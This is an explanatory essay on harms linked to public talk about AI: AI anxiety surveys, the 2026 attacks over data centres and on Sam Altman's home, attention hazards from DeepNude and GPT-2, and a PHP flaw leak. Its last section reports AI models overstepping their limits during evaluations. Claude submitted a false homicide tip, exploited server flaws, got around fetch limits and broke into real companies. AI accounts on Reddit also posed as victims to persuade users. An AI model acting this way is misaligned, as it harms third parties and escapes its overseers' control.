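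Public opinion also seems to have constrained the donors. According to an analysis by The Intercept, reported by HR NEWS, the two biggest networks spent $50.7 million on primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The Intercept's reporter concluded that the industry had pulled back once it saw how the public felt about AI and data centres.

Congress has passed little. The main dispute between the two networks is whether national rules should override state laws, and it divides AI companies as well as politicians. Deadlock leaves people unprotected in states that have no AI laws, but it also keeps stronger state laws in force. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft that would temporarily override some of those laws. It also reports that the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law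 on algorithmic discrimination. A deal between the parties could therefore leave people in Colorado who are turned down by a biased hiring program with less protection than if Congress did nothing.

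## Anxiety, threats and violence

Talk about AI can hurt people by frightening them, even if the fear never changes how they work, vote or invest. Very rarely, a frightened person may attack someone. Surveys can measure how anxious people are about AI, but not where the anxiety comes from. The evidence on violence is mostly a handful of criminal cases, and commentators disagree about what caused them.

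### How researchers measure AI anxiety

The main questionnaire, the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, has 21 statements, none of which mentions extinction. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, for a total between 21 and 147. Eight statements are about learning about AI, such as being afraid to read the instructions for an AI product. Six are about dependence on AI and lost jobs, four are about misuse and loss of control, and three are about humanlike robots.

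*Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* (Hajek, Zwar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,270 adults in January 2025. The mean score was 69.6, or about 3.3 per statement, so the average participant disagreed with the statements slightly more than they agreed. Scores varied widely (standard deviation 32.6). Average scores were highest among women, older people, retired people and people with little education. Retired people are unlikely to have feared for their own jobs, but they may have feared for their children's or dreaded having to learn new technology.

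People who were more anxious about AI also had more symptoms of general anxiety (a correlation of 0.34) and depression (0.32). Differences in AI anxiety statistically account for about 12% of the variation in general anxiety symptoms and 10% in depressive symptoms. But the correlations don't show which came first, and a person who already worries about money, health and the news will probably worry about AI too.

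The sample matched the German population in age, sex and region, but only about one in nine people invited completed the survey. Those who did may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not check.

A Saudi survey, *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024), reported far more alarming figures, with 96% of participants fearing death and 93% anxious about meaninglessness in connection with AI. The researchers recruited 300 people through social media in the second half of 2023, without random selection. They used a general questionnaire about death, fate, guilt and the meaning of life, and put the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before each statement.

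The words added to the statements probably did not make them a measure of fear about AI. Nearly half the participants (48%) said they were unaware of recent developments such as ChatGPT, so many of those who reported a fear of death can hardly have been thinking of those developments. The published answers also imply that 82% of participants rejected the statement "I know life has meaning". Either many people misread the statements or there was an error in recording the answers. A better test would have given half the participants the statements without the added words and compared the two groups.

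Psychiatrists do not treat AI anxiety as a separate illness. In the research review *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, Jo (2026) describes it as a stress response that can worsen existing problems, and finds little evidence that it causes mental disorders. Jo advises doctors to distinguish realistic worries, such as losing a job, from persistent fears that are out of proportion to the threat, and to check whether a patient can still tell what is real.

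### News or experience?

AI anxiety counts as harm from discussion only if people would have been less anxious without it. Jo describes four sources that earlier researchers had proposed for this fear: a person's own experience with AI, seeing or hearing about harm to others, learning about the risks from the media, and a vague unease about the unknown. Fear of human extinction seems especially likely to come from other people's words, because nobody has experienced extinction. Jo lists imagined scenarios, public debates, media stories and experts' warnings among the things that may strengthen it.

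The surveys cannot separate these sources of anxiety. A translator might lose clients to a chatbot and also read every week that AI will wipe out the profession. A high anxiety score would not show how much each contributed. The German questionnaire covered topics from diet to online gaming, but not how much people had read or heard about AI. Even that question would not have shown whether the news caused the anxiety, since anxious people may seek out alarming news.

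Randomised experiments can provide better evidence, but Hoes and Gilardi's experiment on extinction headlines measured opinions rather than distress. Readers can come to think a catastrophe is more likely without becoming more distressed.

To measure distress, researchers could send some volunteers alarming news about AI for several weeks and others equally gloomy news about something else. They could compare the groups' sleep and their scores on a standard questionnaire for anxiety symptoms. If the AI group became no more anxious than the other group, any increase in anxiety would probably be due to bad news in general.

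### The attacks of April 2026

In the early hours of 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, and left a note that read "No data centers". Nobody was hurt, but Gibson's eight-year-old son was at home, and bullets landed a few steps from the table where he plays.

The previous week Gibson had supported a plan to build a data centre in Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighbourhood in his district. Wu reports in *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician* that residents had protested for months. Local organisers feared environmental damage in an area that industry, including a lead facility, had already polluted. According to The New Republic, police had made no arrests by late April.

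Four days after the Indianapolis shooting, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away. Prosecutors say he had struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside.

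The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) describes a document that police allegedly found on the suspect. The document, whose first part was titled "Your Last Warning", called for the killing of AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. According to court filings quoted in The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*, it also discussed "our impending extinction" and said that its writer must "lead by example". Prosecutors say he emailed a version to his former college the same day.

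Moreno-Gama faces two federal charges, over explosives and an unregistered weapon, and eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held* reports that his public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime, at best" and attributed Moreno-Gama's actions to an acute mental health crisis. The defence also says he is autistic.

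At a bail hearing in May, Ward said that Moreno-Gama had sought treatment for problems including psychosis and had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February. The prosecutor replied that Moreno-Gama had spent weeks planning, and complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* reports that the judge accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously ill but kept him in jail to protect the public.

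In June, police were looking for a young woman who they thought might have helped him, according to Maxwell (2026), *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*. She had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. On 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution, though his lawyers were not asking for that at the time. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No jury had yet considered the evidence, so both the prosecution's account of his motive and the defence's account of his illness remained unproven.

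Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a shot from a car near Altman's home. Police arrested two people on suspicion of firing a gun negligently, and The Advocate mentions no link to AI.

These events frightened people well beyond the two households. The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech’s figureheads* quotes a security executive who had seen a clear rise in technology companies' demand for protection. Some of that protection is against threats that would exist even if nobody discussed AI's dangers, since rich and famous people attract attackers for many reasons.

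### The case against extinction rhetoric

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, argues that talk of extinction, rather than fear about jobs or the environment, radicalised the suspect in the attack on Altman, and that it can radicalise "the most vulnerable individuals". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that the language of people who want to pause or stop AI was "out of control" and that its potential to cause violence no longer seemed hypothetical.

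Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, explains how apocalyptic rhetoric might lead to violence. People who believe the world is about to end may tolerate more risk and decide that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. To someone who thinks everyone is about to die, killing an executive can look like self-defence. Abrams notes that the Islamic State used a vision of the end of the world to justify brutality and recruit followers, and that some white supremacists attack people and infrastructure to hasten the collapse of society.

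The suspect's alleged writings fit this explanation. Before the attack, he also told the makers of a podcast that AI would probably end the human race. Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that he discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an online exchange with the podcast's hosts, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering a health insurance executive in 2024.

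An earlier case involved Stop AI, a protest group whose slogans, according to Techdirt, include "AI Will Kill Us All". In November 2025 the group said that one of its co-founders had assaulted a member who refused to let him buy a weapon with the group's money, and had then disappeared. Police later responded to a call about a man making threats near an OpenAI office. It was unclear whether he was the missing co-founder, according to City Journal.

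However, Abrams' historical parallels include only movements that became violent. Testing whether apocalyptic belief makes violence more likely would also require counting the believers who stayed peaceful. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is roughly 100 million adults, and almost none of them attack anyone. Apocalyptic belief on its own is therefore a poor predictor of violence, though it may still raise the risk among people who are already close to violence.

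Abrams also cites Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, who justified nearly 20 years of bombings by saying that modern technology had to be destroyed. His campaign ended long before the current talk about AI, so people can turn violently against technology without such talk. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, argues that the attack on Altman was not a sudden change, because there had been earlier attacks on AI-related targets, most of which went largely unnoticed. If so, part of the apparent rise in violence comes from increased news coverage.

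Another of Abrams' examples is the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat. But Abrams does not show that this belief caused any of the deaths.

The Indianapolis shooting gives the argument even less support. The note was about data centres, and the dispute was over a particular building in one neighbourhood. Someone could be angry about pollution or electricity bills without believing that AI threatens human extinction. Police had not publicly confirmed a motive, and the attacker may have had some other reason and left the note to mislead them.

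### Illness and rhetoric together

Mental illness and rhetoric may both have been necessary for the attack in the Altman case, although people often argue as though only one of them could be to blame. If the suspect would not have acted without the illness, and would not have acted without reading that AI would kill everyone, the attack is a harm from discussion, even though almost everyone else who read the same warnings did nothing.

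It is also possible that illness made him dangerous and talk about AI affected only whom he chose to attack. Without the warnings, he might have attacked a politician or a neighbour instead. In that case the rhetoric would have harmed Altman but might not have increased the total amount of violence.

PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of advanced AI, says in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that the suspect joined its public chat server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None of them openly called for violence, though moderators warned him about an ambiguous one. The suspect's lawyer says he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against AI's dangers, according to Newsday (2026).

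If both accounts are right, he was exposed to warnings about AI for most of two years without attacking anyone, and something else must have changed before April 2026. The psychosis his lawyers describe is an obvious candidate. But his illness may have begun well before he saw a psychiatrist in February, and long exposure to frightening ideas may have made it worse. Medical records and dated messages could help a court or later researchers determine whether his plans began before or after his symptoms.

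Even a complete record of what he read would not show which words influenced him. He had apparently taken in some science fiction as well as campaigners' forums. The New Republic reports that he called himself a "butlerian jihadist" on Instagram, a reference to a war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels.

### What a few attacks can show

Even without knowing what went on in one man's mind, one could ask whether attacks become more frequent as warnings spread. The trouble is that there are too few attacks to tell. If attacks happen independently at an average rate of *r* a year, then:

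chance of exactly one attack in a year = *r* × e<sup>−*r*</sup>

Here e is about 2.718. The table applies the same reasoning to three invented rates.

| Average attacks per year | Chance of none | Chance of exactly one | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% |

A year with one attack is about as likely if the true rate is one every two years as if it is two every year. A single attack in a year is therefore little evidence of whether warnings about extinction have quadrupled the rate or left it unchanged. Attacks may also inspire imitators, which would make one year's count even less informative about the average rate.

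Several years of data would help only if researchers agreed on what to count. A count limited to attempts to kill AI executives might include only the firebombing. Including attacks over data centres would add the Indianapolis shooting, and including vandalism against robotaxis and delivery robots would add many more cases. Extinction rhetoric may affect these kinds of attack very differently, and may not affect some of them at all.

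The technology has changed along with the warnings about it. In the almost three years between the 2023 statement on extinction and the attack on Altman, companies built more data centres and more people began to fear for their jobs. Either change could have led to more violence.

Experiments could test part of the claim. Researchers could give all participants the same estimate of extinction risk, describe it to one group as a problem that laws can reduce and to the other as almost certain doom, and then ask both groups about their support for violence. A difference between the groups would show that wording affects attitudes. But people who endorse violence in a survey rarely commit it, and those most likely to commit it may not answer surveys.

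### Would calmer warnings help?

Even when violence is rare, the risk of it can be a good reason to choose words carefully. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one listener in 50 million commits a murder because of a warning, and that a government values preventing a death at $10 million. The expected loss is then 20 cents per listener. Even a small benefit to each listener would outweigh that, but a speaker who could do the same good in calmer words has no reason to accept the extra risk.

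Abrams wants technology leaders to be open about risks but to avoid "doomerism". The line between the two is hard to draw. Abrams's examples of apocalyptic talk include Altman's rather mild statement to senators that if AI goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". They also include a post in which Anthropic proposed slowing AI worldwide so that people would not lose control of it, yet Abrams quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as an advocate of sober discussion. Anyone who believes that AI might kill everyone will sound apocalyptic to some listeners, however carefully they put it.

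Calls for restraint also apply to the companies. After the attack, Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* points out that in 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and that he signed the 2023 statement. Ball's criticism of campaigners therefore covers only part of the rhetoric. A frightened reader might take a warning more seriously from an executive, who seems to have good reason to play down the danger.

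PauseAI argues that silencing organised groups would make violence more likely, because frightened people would then act alone, with nobody to urge restraint or offer them a peaceful way to help. The suspect in the Altman case had access to such a group and allegedly attacked anyway, but one failure is little evidence of how often the groups succeed. Successes are harder to see, because the news does not cover people who give up violent plans after joining a peaceful campaign.

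The groups' rules had some effect on what he wrote. Stop AI says he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting once moderators said yes. That kept calls for violence off the forum, but it also left nobody there able to talk him out of any violence he was considering. Moderators who receive such a question could reply privately and alert the police if the person's answers are worrying.

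### Promises of disruption

Optimistic talk about AI may also contribute to violence. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports the view that describing AI's spread as both inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. People who expect a loss but believe they can still prevent it will usually try voting, protest or lawsuits. If powerful companies keep telling them that nothing can stop the change, those efforts look pointless, and a few people may conclude that force is their only option.

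The New Republic similarly criticizes executives who alternate between warning that AI could exterminate humanity and predicting that it will take people's jobs, while ignoring ordinary worries about prices and work. It connects this messaging to wider public anger. In a March 2026 Gallup survey, for example, the share of Generation Z who felt angry about AI had risen from 22% to 31%.

This explanation fits the Indianapolis shooting better than extinction rhetoric does, though only if the attacker felt that lawful opposition had failed. A city commission had met the previous week to vote on rezoning the land, and residents had filled the room to object. But opponents of data centres were winning elsewhere. On the day of the shooting, Maine's House of Representatives voted to block most new data centres in the state until November 2027.

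The evidence for this view is no better than the evidence that talk of extinction leads to violence. It rests on the same few attacks and on a plausible account of how people reason. The two explanations overlap, because a warning that AI will certainly kill everyone is also a claim that disruption is inevitable. If feeling helpless drives people to violence, speakers could reduce the danger by explaining what listeners can lawfully do, whether the subject is extinction or unemployment.

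### Peaceful critics under suspicion

Peaceful campaigners may also suffer when others blame them for an attack. After the 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home, some online commentators called the suspect a "PauseAI activist". PauseAI replied that he had held no role in the organisation and had not taken part in its campaigns or events. It accused a handful of commentators of using the attack to discredit the whole movement. The Future of Life Institute, which also warns about advanced AI, condemned the attack on the day it happened in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026).

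Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who studies anti-technology extremism, warned in Fortune (2026) that it is easy to confuse people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. Lubrano also thinks "lone wolf" is a misleading name for people who attack technology, because they belong to online communities that share their ideas. These views are compatible, since an attacker can pick up ideas in a community where almost everyone rejects violence.

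Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that spreading such ideas had consequences. Jason Wolfe, who works at the company on making AI models reflect human values, publicly objected to grouping all critics together as "doomers" and suggesting that they should not voice their concerns. He acknowledged that a small number of people might have encouraged the violence. After reading Lehane's full remarks, Wolfe softened his criticism, saying that Lehane had recognized legitimate reasons to question AI.

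An attack can also help a movement's moderates. Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies social movements, told Duffy that movements often produce a radical fringe whose actions can make the moderate groups more credible. Officials who refused to meet PauseAI before April 2026 might prefer it to the radicals. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI, worries more that violence will make the whole movement look bad.

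Researchers could check which effect is larger by comparing the groups' donations, new members and meetings with legislators before and after the attack. They could also remind a random half of survey participants about the firebombing before asking everyone whether they support a pause in AI development. If the reminder lowered support, the crime would be hurting the peaceful campaigners who condemned it.

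## Publicity that spreads harmful uses

A news report can increase misuse of an AI tool even if the report condemns the tool and reveals nothing secret. Readers tempted to misuse such a tool learn that it exists, that it works well enough to alarm people, and that others want it. The report is therefore an attention hazard, and its harm is the extra misuse by people who would otherwise have found the tool much later or not at all.

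### The DeepNude app

In 2019 an app called DeepNude used AI to turn photos of clothed women into fake nude pictures. It received little attention until the news site Motherboard covered it that June, according to TechSpot's *Deepfake app that turned photos of women into nudes yanked* (2019). By then it had been on sale for a few months. The News Minute's *DeepNude app, which created fake nude pics of women, pulled down* reports that its popularity "skyrocketed" on 26 June, after several media reports, and that heavy traffic made it hard to download. The server crashed, and the creator withdrew the app the next day. He had expected only "a few sales every month", according to a statement quoted in Information Professionals Association's *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline*.

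The coverage almost certainly caused the rush, because the app had been available for months and the crowd arrived on the day of the reports. The amount of abuse that followed is harder to estimate. Some visitors were probably reporters or merely curious, and a server set up for a few sales a month can crash under a fairly small crowd.

The coverage also ended official sales, but copies remained. According to AFP (2019), both the makers and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against this kind of abuse, predicted that some would circulate. In July a Singapore newspaper reported that a 27-year-old woman had found a fake nude picture of herself, made from an ordinary photo, on a sex forum. Poynter (2019) attributes such pictures to the app and reports that its code was still available online. Whoever made the picture may have learned of the app from the news, the forum or a friend.

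The coverage could therefore have reduced abuse or increased it. As an invented example, suppose that without the coverage the app would have sold ten copies a month for five years, and all 600 buyers would have abused it. If the coverage instead led 20,000 people to get a copy, and more than 3% of them abused it, the coverage did more harm than good. Researchers could measure the effect on demand by comparing searches for apps named in a news story with searches for similar apps it didn't name.

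### Withholding GPT-2

A developer can also draw attention to a danger by announcing that it is withholding a model. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce abuse and spam. The company knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

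OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model drew more attention than the model's writing did, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarises the complaint of many academics that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it to generate hype. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher whose post appears on Zeus News, thought that any of dozens of laboratories might have produced similar work within a month or two. A few journalists had tried the full model before the announcement, and EFF, a digital rights group, complained about the headlines that followed, such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse". People who work on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision.

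If the critics were right that the model was ordinary, the publicity mainly exaggerated what AI could do, but if the model was dangerous, as OpenAI said, spammers and propagandists also learned from the publicity that such tools worked.

Withholding the model also gave researchers a reason to copy it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding it back was futile. Another researcher planned to publish a copy in defiance of OpenAI, but decided against it after talking to the company and others.

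OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. By then it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the August version's (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10), which made OpenAI more willing to release it.

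The lack of misuse does not show that the delay worked. People may have left GPT-2 alone because they could get only the weaker versions, or because even the full model would have been little use to them. OpenAI also admitted that it could not know about every threat. Still, the company found no abuse resulting from nine months of publicity about how people might abuse the model, so the attention hazard was probably small in this case.

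### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

Both sides of the argument over GPT-2 borrowed ideas from computer security. Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell its maker and publish only after the maker has had time to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether the same practice makes sense for AI, or whether publishing AI research would help attackers more than defenders.

Attackers gain most from a publication if they could not have discovered its contents themselves but are able to use them. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Which attackers fall within it depends on what researchers publish. A scientific insight mainly helps experts, while working code helps people who could not have written it. An easy-to-use tool can help almost anyone.

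Defenders gain most from publicity if they did not already know about the problem and have people available to work on it. They also need a working solution that they can distribute cheaply. A software company can often write a fix within weeks and send it to millions of computers. By contrast, in 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that hotels and offices use, and there was no simple remedy except to replace the system.

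A simple model shows how these conditions interact:

successful attacks = number of attackers × share of targets still exposed

Suppose all targets are exposed before disclosure and each attacker tries one target. If disclosure multiplies the number of attackers by *k*, it reduces successful attacks only when the share of targets still exposed falls below 1/*k*. The numbers in the table are invented.

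| Case | Attackers before and after disclosure | Targets still exposed afterwards | Successful attacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw with an easy fix | 10, then 50 | 10% | 10, then 5 |
| The same flaw, which most attackers already knew | 40, then 50 | 10% | 40, then 5 |
| Phone fraud with cloned voices | 10, then 50 | 80% | 10, then 40 |

Shevlane and Dafoe expect many harmful uses of AI to resemble the last row. They cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone. People rely on voices to recognise one another, and no company can change this with a software update. Software might detect cloned voices, but it would have to monitor private calls and would sometimes flag genuine voices. Attackers can also use a detector to learn how to avoid detection, a risk that OpenAI acknowledged when it released a detector for GPT-2's text.

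One paper tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. The conclusion rests on argument rather than measurement, and the paper's framework deliberately leaves out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and public oversight of laboratories.

People often defend publication by saying that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to set this aside and ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. The same advice suits journalists. One newspaper achieves little by leaving out an app's name if ten others print it, but if all eleven newspapers reason this way, they will all print the name.

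By these standards, the DeepNude coverage was risky. The app required no skill to use, and women had no practical way to protect photos that were already online. The main benefit of the coverage to potential victims was that the creator stopped selling the app.

### The PHP leak of October 2026

Disclosure is usually easier to justify for software flaws, but the timing matters. The programming language PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose language is known. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026) reports that a PHP developer had noticed signs of a serious flaw in 2024, but the project could not agree on a fix. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif showed that attackers could use the flaw to take over a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. OpenAI and another company, Wiz, later reported further ways to attack.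 The investigators used AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, though people evaluated the findings.

The PHP project planned to publish its fixes on 22 October, but word leaked two days earlier. The table draws mainly on *PHP2Shell*, in which the security company Fastly combines the project's account with its own records.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' identification numbers spread online, without technical details |
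| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces that it will release the fixes on 21 October, a day early |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of a working attack |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon records the first of that day's attempted attacks |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool with the flaws' nickname |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes |

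One of the people who leaked the news was a self-employed consultant who wanted to warn other PHP users. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that he had heard there was no embargo and that he later apologised.

The most visible harm was disruption. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations that could not install the fixes to take their systems offline. London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia were among those that did so as a precaution, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Australia's cybersecurity agency took down the site that carried its advice. Some of this would have happened without the leak, because attackers can study any fix as soon as it is public, and organisations are exposed until they install it.

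The head of the internet company Cloudflare said it saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the official disclosure, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. Most attempts therefore followed the disclosure rather than the leak. Not all the traffic was hostile. About a third of the requests that Fastly stored from tools with the flaws' nickname were self-described defensive checks.

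SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no widespread exploitation as of 26 October and no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation, although a researcher had recorded successful attacks on decoy servers. The first confirmed break-ins emerged a few days later. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026) describes a campaign that began on 23 October and reached organisations with links to the American government. Only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed by mid-November.

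That campaign began after the date PHP had originally planned to publish its fixes, so the attackers could probably have carried it out without the leak. The leak may have given them a head start of a day or so, and earlier break-ins may still be discovered. But at least one attacker apparently didn't need the leak, since Amazon found an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October. The leak also brought the fixes forward, which left anyone who already knew about the flaws less time to use them.

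The warning itself was valuable. PHP's official notice gave only the date and the severity, and urged administrators to prepare. Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026) advised them to list every computer running PHP and find out who was responsible for updating it. Japan's prime minister posted a public warning, which @IT's reporter thought would help engineers persuade managers to accept service interruptions.

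Even so, many owners did not update, or could not. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that updates surged on 22 and 23 October and then fell sharply. Nearly a week after the release, only about a quarter of the PHP services that revealed their version were running a fixed one, and 32.5 million appeared vulnerable. The true number may be lower, because some suppliers fix a flaw without changing the version number. Owners who had not updated after a week would have gained little from an extra day's notice.

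The leak therefore seems to have done modest net harm. It forced a hurried response to a danger that PHP would have announced anyway, and no evidence so far connects it to a particular break-in. If the project had planned to wait another year, the leak might have done more good than harm, because attackers already seemed to know about the flaws.

### Naming a danger without supplying the means

Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* defends a company that confirmed the PHP leak but withheld technical details, and criticises a researcher who published a working demonstration before the fixes were released. Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions support this distinction, because site owners could prepare once they knew a serious flaw existed, while a working demonstration was more useful to people who could not have built an attack themselves.

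The timing of the attacks also fits this, but only loosely. Fastly saw no tools with the flaws' nickname until about 13 hours after the identification numbers leaked, and the first appeared roughly eight hours after Calif's video. However, advice on how to block the attack may also have leaked that night, and an attacker who started with only the numbers might have needed 13 hours anyway. Fastly declined to say what prompted any particular tool.

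Publishing a fix early can also help attackers. The security company Chainguard released software containing the fix more than six hours before the agreed time, which let attackers study the changes before most other users could install the fix. Its chief executive defended the decision, saying he had consulted several researchers and made the fix available to everyone rather than only to customers.

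How much a name helps abusers depends on what it refers to. Someone who knows that PHP has a flaw still has to work out how to exploit it, and website owners need the name to know what to update. With an app like DeepNude, the name may be all a would-be abuser needs. A journalist can warn readers that people are making fake nude pictures from ordinary photos, and tell victims where to get help, without identifying the app or describing how convincing its pictures are. Leaving out the name makes it harder for the public to put pressure on the companies that host the app or process its payments, but the journalist can give those companies the name privately.

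## How these harms compare with those of AI research

AI research can hurt people even if nobody talks about it. Whether it does more harm than public discussion depends on which harms one counts.

### Accidents during testing

In July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented tasks for randomly chosen web pages and performed them. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that on 18 July the model filled in the site's form as if it might know something about a real murder.

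The tip went to spam and never reached an investigator. But Anthropic did not notice it until 28 September and did not tell the police until 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) quotes the police calling the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after telling the police. The report describes four kinds of misbehaviour. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what it could fetch. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but outsiders cannot easily check this because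 the report leaves out the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Other accidents did more damage. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through the records of 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Its task was to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of text. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but someone had set up the test machines wrongly, so it did.

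In four of the six runs, Claude attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, taking passwords and reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's systems. In the sixth run, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after working out that the company was real.

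### People studied without their consent

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They did not tell the users or the moderators. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), their accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

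The researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the experiment. In the first, a model saw only the post, and its comments won deltas 17% of the time. In the second, the model also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments, and the rate was 18%. The third used a model trained on comments that had won deltas, and the rate was 9%. The rate for ordinary users was about 3%.

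The results are weaker than they look. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analyzed only the 478 that users didn't later delete, and people may be more likely to delete some kinds of post than others. The 3% also came from comments people happened to write, not from a randomly assigned group. The most intrusive part of the experiment, guessing an author's personal traits, seems to have added little, raising the success rate by only about a percentage point.

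After revealing the experiment, the moderators released an archive of the comments with Reddit's permission. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them and found that 43% claimed a personal identity or experience and 46% referred to the other person's. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, so by their account a person had approved these claims.

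The university told the moderators that the risks were minimal, but gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Casey Fiesler, who studies information science at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were not debating bots. Swissinfo reports that a data-protection official was concerned about user profiling.

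Some of the distress began only when the moderators told users about the experiment, so discussion was also a cause of it. But it would be perverse to blame the moderators for telling users that they had been deceived.

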